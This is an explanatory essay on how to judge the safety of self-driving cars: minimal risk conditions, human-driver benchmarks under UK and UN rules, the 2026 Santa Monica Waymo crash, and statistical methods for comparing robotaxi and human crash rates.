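It can also be unclear whether a car is in a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably a Level 3 system if it pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, until a remote worker helps. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company could describe a car stuck at a junction as either safely stopped or still on its trip, and the rules on restarting would apply only if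 the company described it as safely stopped.

The decision itself is hard because both options carry risk. Let *s* be the expected harm from each minute that the car stays where it is, *T* the number of minutes until a crew can collect it, and *m* the expected harm from moving it now. Moving it is better when

*sT* > *m*

Suppose a crew is 30 minutes away and moving the car scores 5 on the invented scale. If waiting in a motorway lane scores 2 a minute, the total is 60 and the car should move. If the car is on the hard shoulder and waiting there scores 0.05 a minute, the total is 1.5, so it should stay even though it might be able to drive.

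The remote worker has to estimate these values mostly from the car's own data, and the car may have stopped because of a faulty sensor. Kröger and Brettin describe several ways moving can make things worse. The link could drop halfway through the manoeuvre, or a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to the stationary car may not expect it to pull out. Even if the rain has stopped and the car is working properly, rejoining fast traffic from the shoulder may be riskier than waiting. The worker may also find that staying and moving both carry an unacceptable risk, and Kröger and Brettin warn that choosing between them could raise legal problems.

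Kröger and Brettin consider only private cars, and they note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles from a fleet. Smith observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require releasing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each request for help separately.

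## Which human driver should the car be compared with?

After a crash, a company can argue that a human driver would have done no better. The strength of that argument depends on which driver the company means. It could mean the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, or anyone who is sober and watching the road. It could also mean a careful and competent driver, or one who never causes a crash. The choice also affects how safe a car must be before a regulator lets it carry passengers.

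Before Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act, two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, asked companies, charities and individuals which safety standard they preferred for self-driving cars. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), records that of 89 respondents, 24 wanted the cars to be safer than the average human driver, 22 wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful one, and 5 chose the standard of a driver "who does not cause a fault accident". The other 38 proposed variants or something else. Everyone agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, and nobody argued that the economic or social benefits would justify more injuries.

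### The average driver

The main argument for comparing the car with the average driver is that waiting for a safer car would lead to more deaths. If a fleet is 5 or 10% safer than the traffic it replaces, it prevents some injuries immediately, and its developer can improve it with experience. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders warned that too high a standard would deprive people of these benefits for years and cause "needless casualties". The average is also the easiest standard to base on real data, because governments already count crashes.

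A small number of bad drivers can greatly raise the average crash rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sober and attentive drivers cover 90% of all miles and crash once every million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashes 20% less often than this average has 1.52 crashes per million miles, 52% more than the attentive drivers. If the fleet replaces good and bad drivers in equal proportion, the roads become safer overall, but a passenger who switches from a sober, attentive taxi driver to a robotaxi is more likely to be in a crash.

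The Law Commissions also make an argument about blame. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving, so society clearly doesn't accept those crashes as a normal part of transport. A self-driving car has no driver to punish. If it only has to match the average human driver, occasional crashes of the kind drunk drivers cause become accepted as normal. This argument helps explain why people might reject a fleet that meets the lower standard, though it doesn't show that the standard would lead to more deaths.

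The average also depends on which drivers are counted. Road deaths are more than four times as common in some American states and EU countries as in Great Britain, so the Law Commissions want a comparison with British drivers. Other respondents said a self-driving bus should be compared with human-driven buses, which are much safer than cars. Thatcham Research, the British test centre, wanted the comparison to be with a human using the best driver assistance on the market.

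A fleet can also do better than the human average while shifting risk from one group to another. Transport for London reported 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among the city's pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2019, and 575 among people in cars. A car that protected its passengers well but did slightly worse around cyclists could still improve some overall figures.

### The driver who never causes a crash

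Supporters of the fault-free driver thought this standard would be easier to measure than "competent and careful" and more demanding than the average-driver standard. But a clean record is weak evidence that a particular person drives carefully. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, used American statistics to give the Law Commissions a rough estimate of one crash per driver every 50,000 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would take 137 years to drive that long, so most careless drivers also have long spells without a crash.

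Fault is also the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to prevent injuries. A driver who hits a pedestrian stepping out where she shouldn't may be blameless and still have had time to stop. One respondent, CertiCAV, suggested replacing the legal idea of fault with a technical definition that a machine could check. That would make the standard easier to apply, but someone would still have to decide how much a car must do to avoid crashes when other people make mistakes.

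### Attentive or careful?

Removing the worst drivers from the statistics is one way to bring the human baseline closer to a good driver. The Law Commissions suggest subtracting all deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, on drugs or over the alcohol limit. The remaining drivers are legally entitled to be on the road, but some are tired or looking at a phone.

A driver can be sober and attentive without being careful. An attentive driver quickly notices a van pulling out, but a careful driver would also have slowed down beforehand because the van's indicator was on. A competent driver has the skill to do both well. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, insurers and others preferred to compare the car with a careful and competent driver because they thought the public would expect at least that much from a machine.

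This standard is hard to apply because nobody has a list of careful and competent drivers whose crashes could be counted. Respondents tried to make it more exact. Cycling UK proposed that a self-driving car should never do anything that would lose a human points in a driving test, and the International Underwriting Association asked for rates of incidents and their severity. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and that a minister should publish a measurable standard.

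### How a legal phrase becomes seconds and metres

The guidance in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a numerical model of how a competent and careful driver responds to a few motorway conflicts, such as a vehicle cutting in from the next lane. Once the other vehicle has drifted further than it normally would within its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk. After another 0.75 seconds, the driver brakes at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

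For a driver who has to stop completely from a speed *v*, with a total delay *t* and braking *b*, the distance is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the car travels about 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking and another 18 metres while braking, for a total of 37 metres. This assumes the brakes reach full force instantly. If they take 0.6 seconds, the car travels about 5 metres further.

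In a cut-in, the driver only has to slow to the other vehicle's speed. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by another 2.0 metres during braking, or 8.4 metres in total. If the gap is 10 metres when the drift becomes noticeable, the modelled driver would avoid the crash, so the automated car should too. If it is 7 metres, the modelled driver would crash, and the guidance does not expect the automated car to prevent the collision.

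The standard therefore becomes easier for the car to meet as the modelled driver reacts more slowly. Adding a quarter of a second to the driver's delay would raise the required gap from 8.4 to 9.8 metres and excuse every crash at gaps between those distances. Whoever sets these numbers, which look like facts about people, also decides which crashes the manufacturer has to prevent.

This driver also does nothing until the risk is obvious and then brakes hard, which isn't how careful people drive. The fuzzy safety model, developed by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, allows for some anticipation. In fuzzy logic a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model gives one score, *P*, for how unsafe the gap would be if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and another, *C*, for how close the two vehicles already are to an unavoidable crash. The driver's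 braking is then

*P* × *b*₁ if *C* = 0

*b*₁ + *C* × (*b*₂ − *b*₁) if *C* > 0

where *b*₁ is comfortable braking and *b*₂ is the hardest possible. With 3 and 7.6 metres per second squared for these, a *P* of 0.5 produces gentle braking at 1.5, and a *C* of 0.5 produces firm braking at 5.3. Because it eases off early, this driver can avoid some crashes that the first one can't, and is a harder driver for the automated car to match. But the scores describe vehicles that the driver can already see. They give no reason to slow down beside a row of parked cars.

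### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a modelled driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes always on" the conflict. NIEON expects other road users to carry on as normal, and the modelled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly their behaviour contradicts that expectation. A pedestrian who bolts into the road contradicts it almost at once, while a car that drifts slowly over a lane line does so gradually, so the modelled driver takes longer to respond. Waymo fitted the timing to the responses of real drivers in crashes and near misses, and uses the model to simulate how such a driver would have braked or steered in a particular conflict.

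NIEON is a much tougher comparison than the average driver, because nobody watches the right part of the road all the time. The British government says in its *Statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) that a comparison with an "ideal human driver" of this kind may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions". Whether it does depends on how the conflict began, because NIEON models how someone responds once a conflict has started. A careful driver might have approached it differently, and that difference became important in Santa Monica.

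### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car, now empty, turned left into 24th Street and hit a 9-year-old girl who was running across the road. She had minor injuries.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that cameras recorded five vehicles queueing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The street was dry and the light was good.

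*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives neither of the other speeds.

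If the figures are right, the car reacted well. At 0.774 g, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.3 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. To account for this difference, the car would have had to start braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner than the modelled driver, so the result is sensitive to small errors in the human reaction time.

It is unclear whether the car should have been going 17 mph when children were arriving, a crossing guard was on duty, and the car had just stopped outside the school. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these circumstances, how the system is meant to behave near schools, and whether it obeys posted speed limits.

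A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253. A car that began braking equally hard at the same point would therefore have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. That range includes 15 mph, the limit in the zone that ended 12 metres earlier.

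The table extends this to the human driver. It uses the 1.15-second delay and 0.774 g braking from Regulation 157, which imply that the girl was about 10 metres away when she became visible. For the car, it uses 0.87 seconds, the delay that reproduces Waymo's figures.

| Approach speed | Speed at which the attentive driver hits the girl | Speed at which the Waymo car hits her |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
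| 16 mph | 11 mph | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 7 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

These are not reconstructions. NIEON's timing may differ from Regulation 157's, and because the girl was running, a slower car would have met her at a different point in the road or not at all. With a shorter human delay, the driver would have had to approach at slightly under 14 mph to stop. Still, under these assumptions, an ordinary attentive driver approaching 3 mph more slowly would have done better than the car did with its faster reaction.

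Waymo's comparison puts the human in "this same situation", apparently at the same speed. It shows that the car responded faster than an attentive driver would have, but because it starts from that situation, it can't show whether a careful driver would have been in it.

Waymo has a reasonable defense. The car was already traveling 8 mph below the speed limit. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on self-driving cars, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones. He adds that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. Police said she had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo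 student collision*. It's also easy to name the right speed after a crash. A car that slowed to 14 mph beside every large parked vehicle would be a nuisance on most streets.

Riggs's point is good if the car is compared with the average driver, and the police account would matter a great deal if the car were compared with a driver who is never at fault. Neither does much to show that the car matched a careful driver. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is one of the clearest signs that a child might run out, and it was there before she did. On the public evidence, the car probably did as well as an attentive driver would have, but there is real doubt about whether it did as well as a careful one.

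The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its preliminary account of March 2026. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November but reported no outcome.

### The standard in the UN rules

UN Regulation 185 requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British consultation. It calls this a "general concept". Regulation 157 could pair similar wording with a driver model because it covers one kind of road and a few conflicts. The newer Regulation 185 also has to cover city streets, junctions and children getting out of cars, for which there is no agreed model. Manufacturers therefore have to argue in their safety cases that they meet the standard, and the authority has to judge whether the human driver they chose for comparison was good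 enough.

A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is meant to harmonise the rules more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it too relies on a safety case, backed by tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. China's representative told the drafting group in January that her country's regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions. Countries could therefore assume different reaction times for the same careful driver.

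### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act allows a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, but the government's draft principles, published for consultation in June 2026, would require cars only to match that driver. The government's reasons are that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, that a higher one would go beyond the UN rules, and that the extra requirements would delay deployment. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the careful and competent standard and 39% had opposed it.

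The draft sets out ten principles for how such a driver behaves. Two of them apply directly to a case like Santa Monica, since they call for a car to "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively" and to adapt its driving to road conditions. A fast reaction would not satisfy those principles if the car had ignored obvious warnings. But the draft doesn't specify how slowly a car should pass a school, so an assessor would still have to decide that.

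The consultation considers and rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon, and local crash records are uneven. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister who has to decide whether to authorise a car in the first place. (How many miles such a comparison needs is a separate problem.)

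These are good reasons not to make crash numbers a test that cars must pass before they are allowed on the road. They are weaker reasons for having no number at all, because the Law Commissions wanted the standard mainly for cars already in use, where it could reassure the public after a crash or justify taking the cars off the road. The Commissions recommended that the standard include a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain. The draft doesn't require such a comparison. It does say that the human data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules, so a company could not simply reuse a comparison with average drivers in Arizona.

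The government proposes to test behaviour instead of setting a numerical safety target. It expects that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, and would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

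An examiner can judge things that a reaction-time model leaves out, such as whether a car slows down near a school. But a driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume abilities they don't test. Someone who drives well for an hour will almost certainly recognise a child in fancy dress or understand that a flooded road is dangerous, whereas a car that drives equally well might not. To infer from good behaviour in tests that a fleet is safe, the government needs evidence from many unusual situations, which is why simulation and track tests matter so much.

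Some critics doubt that self-driving cars should be compared with human drivers before they are allowed on the road. The government's *Summary of responses and next steps* (2026), which covers 80 replies to an earlier call for evidence, reports that several respondents thought a human benchmark, especially the average driver, would lock in an unambitious standard. People hold railways and airlines to much higher standards. Some suggested that authorities should first check whether a company had followed good engineering practice, and compare its cars with human drivers later, once enough data existed. This avoids claiming to know a crash rate in advance, but it doesn't give the public a simple answer to how safe the cars are supposed to be.

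### What the public understands by it

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Three workshops were for drivers and three were for people who don't drive. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars and 45% weren't sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable.

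That rise reflects the explanation participants were given as much as the standard itself. The organisers showed them a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above average, as a "golden standard", and the researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Without that explanation, they disagreed about what it meant. In one group, some thought it should describe the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought half of all drivers already qualified. The sample was also small and not nationally representative.

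When participants worked through examples of road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. That is a stricter standard than any of the driver models, which all accept that some crashes are unavoidable. People might therefore reject a company's defense of a crash if it relies on a simulated human driver. In the survey after the workshops, 35 of 84 people said they would most trust independent certification or audits, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants said they distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers, and in Santa Monica the company that ran the car also built the model of the human driver.

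## How are crash rates compared fairly, and how many miles does it take?

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, but these numbers are collected differently for robotaxis and human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in federal records over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million in police records, so Waymo's rate appears 83% higher. After adjusting for what each set of records counts as a crash, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

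Teoh and colleagues did this study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It is the main comparison that Waymo did not write, although the crash descriptions and mileage come from Waymo. Two of its three authors had earlier worked with researchers from Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities on *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which makes fifteen recommendations for such studies. The first is to make the crashes and miles comparable between the automated fleet and the human baseline. Where a bias remains, *RAVE Checklist* recommends testing how much it affects the result, or choosing the approach that makes the automated fleet look worse.

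### Counting the crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park could count. Most human crash data come from police reports, but about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, according to the national estimates that Waymo uses. Unless a comparison corrects for this, human drivers look safer than they are.

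One correction accounts for human drivers' unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, only 68 of every 100 are recorded, so the recorded rate must be multiplied by 1.47. Waymo applies this correction in its headline comparison, which shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Without it, the figure would be about 74%. The correction could be too large, because drivers in a given city may report more of their crashes than the national estimate implies.

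Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi data. They began with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

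They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the maybes, which makes the robotaxis look worse. Waymo's driverless cars had 25 of the yeses and 39 of the maybes, which make up the 64 crashes in the main result.

This test is subjective, and the whole conclusion depends on it, but the authors would have had to be wrong very often to reverse the result. Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate. To reach that number, 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected would have to belong in the count. Counting only the crashes that were a definite yes on this test would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers.

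The federal reports also note whether the police were involved, which allows a rough check. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes judged "no", 42% of those judged "maybe" and 68% of those judged "yes". If those shares hold for driverless Waymo cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. Using that number instead of the authors' judgement gives a crash rate 59% below the human rate.

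A harder problem is that the companies write the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only 7. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions.

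### Counting the miles

Companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that met their criteria, but they could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage. Mileage for human drivers comes from government estimates for each urban area.

Robotaxi crash rates should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, because a robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Using the number of crashes instead makes robotaxis look about 1.8 times as bad as they are.

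The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet averages 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for humans, and another averages 500,000, compared with 250,000 for humans. Both fleets go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

A fair comparison requires more than a mileage figure. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, the result also depends on the roads, places and conditions in which each side drove.

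### Matching roads, places and years

Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways for public trips during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorway crashes and miles from the human figures. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have lowered the human crash rate.

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers have to come from the same years because human driving changes too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that during the pandemic, Americans drove less but the death rate per mile rose by 23%. Comparing a fleet with human drivers from the wrong year could make it appear safer or more dangerous even if the fleet hadn't changed.

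Human crash rates vary even within one city, so a fair comparison has to account for where a fleet drives. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe an automated fleet that first drove in parts of San Francisco with fewer crashes than the county average. After it became a commercial taxi service, it spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate on its routes was over 30% above the average. Comparing the fleet with the whole county would have overstated its relative safety at first and understated it later.

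For this reason, Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas, so their San Francisco includes Oakland and other nearby places where Waymo mostly did not operate. They put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its figure falls to about 4.6, still more than three times as high. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between the busy centre and the wider region. The lower human rate for the wider region is harder for Waymo to beat, but the weighted rate relies more on Waymo's own modelling.

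Some differences remain because nobody has the human mileage data needed to correct for them. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, possibly because it drives more at night. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Night driving is riskier and slow streets produce less severe crashes, so these two biases may partly cancel out.

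### What the IIHS study found

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

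(The paper itself gives the Austin difference as 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, presumably because of rounding.)

The bottom row combines cities that make up different shares of the human and Waymo miles. Los Angeles, for example, accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each city, it would have had 192 crashes across all of them. It had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the headline result. Matching by year as well makes the reduction 69%.

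San Francisco has the smallest improvement of the three cities with more than a couple of crashes, likely in part because of the broad area and perhaps also because of the mileage data. Official human mileage there rose 29% in 2024 while recorded crashes fell slightly, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error or a change in reporting. With the previous year's human crash rate, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco in 2024 would be 48% instead of 31%. In Phoenix, the estimates moved the other way, which made human drivers look worse. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 compared with $1,000 in the other two states.

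The results vary by type of crash. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Waymo cars crashed with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on three crashes, too few to draw a conclusion from. The authors thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes.

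Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe", and that the results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later. Reading every crash description by hand will not work for much larger fleets, so they want NHTSA to require standard mileage reports and improve its crash records.

### Nobody in the car to get hurt

Of the 64 crashed Waymo cars, 31 were empty. An empty car cannot have an injured occupant, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Only 6 of the empty cars were in crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied ones. If the share had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 cars instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. So empty cars explain some, but not most, of the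 difference in injuries.

Waymo points to airbag deployments as another check, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. It reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same reduction as for injuries.

Empty cars also add traffic, which could cancel out the benefit. Waymo argues that total miles would have to increase by more than 80% for this to happen, but its own figures imply that the threshold is higher. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they could drive more than five miles for each human mile they replace before the number of injury crashes rose. With the IIHS ratio for police-reportable crashes, the limit is about three miles. The calculation changes if robotaxis replace bus trips or walking.

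### Do other comparisons agree?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and other researchers, mostly from Waymo, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Carscoops covered the update in September in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. The table compares the reductions in injury crashes, and its earlier figures come from Human Progress.

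| Type of crash | Reduction at 56.7 million miles | Reduction at 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 96% | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclist | 82% | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 82% | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 74% | 82% |

The results barely changed as the mileage grew almost fivefold, although the later column includes the earlier miles. Rear-end crashes improved least in the update, by 48%, and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Its cars can do less to prevent being hit from behind.

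The IIHS study is also only partly independent of Waymo's, because Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from the 56.7-million-mile paper and studied mostly the same crashes. Two different methods found a large reduction, which is good evidence that the method did not create it, but the studies are not separate samples of Waymo's driving.

Insurance claims avoid the police-report problem, because a claim depends on someone asking for money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles. The researchers also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, whose safety features might explain part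 of the gap, and still found reductions of 86% and 90%. These are third-party liability claims, so they give more weight to crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible, whereas a crash rate counts every crash involving a Waymo car, including those where it was standing still.

Jang's comparison of crash types does not use mileage. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA and compares each crash type's share of self-driving crashes with its share of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The ranges reflect different definitions of a reportable crash. The finding about turning depends more than the single-vehicle finding on the language model's classification, which nobody can check directly against the federal data.

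Each crash type's share of the total doesn't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often. In the IIHS data, being hit from behind accounts for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, but it happens to Waymo less often per mile. Its share is larger because Waymo's rate for other crashes is even further below the human rate.

Jang also found that towing can be a misleading sign of a serious crash. Companies often collect a car that cannot resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Counting every tow makes reversing crashes look ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

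### Why Tesla's figures are not comparable

Tesla's safety claim for Full Self-Driving covers supervised driving, so a mistake that the driver corrects in time doesn't count as a crash. The crash rate therefore measures the driver and the software together, and is weak evidence of how often the software would crash alone. Waymo's driverless miles involve no such driver, although remote workers sometimes help the cars.

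Drivers also choose when to use a supervised system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and that the system makes no difference to either rate. If 80% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, its crash rate is 1.6 per million miles. If 30% of ordinary driving is on motorways, the human rate is 3.1. The system then appears to prevent nearly half of all crashes, even though it prevents none. The same can happen if drivers switch the system off in bad weather, or if researchers compare new cars with old ones.

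A fair study would match roads, weather, vehicles and types of crash, and include crashes that happen shortly after the driver takes over. It would still measure only supervised driving. It is also a mistake to call the system dangerous based on the number of Tesla's crash reports alone. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that most Level 2 reports involve Teslas, and attributes this more to fleet size than to a higher risk per mile.

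### What can two crashes tell us?

Austin looks slightly worse than human driving, but with only two crashes the true rate could be almost anything. Statisticians usually model crash counts with a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing *n* crashes when the average is *μ* is

*e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*n* / *n*!

The 95% interval covers the averages at which the observed count of two crashes would not be surprising. Its lower end is 0.24, where the chance of seeing two or more crashes is only 2.5%, and its upper end is 7.22, where the chance of seeing two or fewer is also 2.5%. Dividing both by the 0.555 million miles driven in Austin gives an interval of about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate there could have been anywhere from one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

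For larger counts there is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of a count *n* has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. Waymo's 64 crashes give 1/8, or 0.125. The human count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

0.32 × *e*^(±1.96 × 0.125) ≈ 0.25 to 0.40

Even at the upper end of the interval Teoh and colleagues report, Waymo's crash rate is 60% below the human rate. Roughly halving the width of the interval would take four times as many crashes.

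The interval accounts only for chance. Counting only the definite "yes" answers in the reasonable-person test gives a ratio of 0.12, far outside the interval. The choice of area used for the human baseline can matter just as much, and driving more miles will not reduce either problem.

### How many miles without a death?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. A fleet with that rate would have had about 1.1 involvements on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, and a 33% chance (*e*^(−1.1)) of having none.

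With no events, the upper limit on the rate is simple to derive. Let *r* be the true rate and *m* the number of miles. The chance of seeing nothing is *e*^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when

*rm* = ln 20 ≈ 3

After *m* miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the fatal crash rate is below 3/*m* per mile (the rule of three). For 50 million miles, the limit is 6 per 100 million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate.

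Rearranged, the rule gives the mileage needed as 3 divided by the rate for human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. The 2024 rate of 1.20, from Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives 250 million. The IIHS figure for city streets gives only 136 million, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. All three distances are enough only if the fleet has no fatal crash along the way, and they show only that it is no worse than human drivers.

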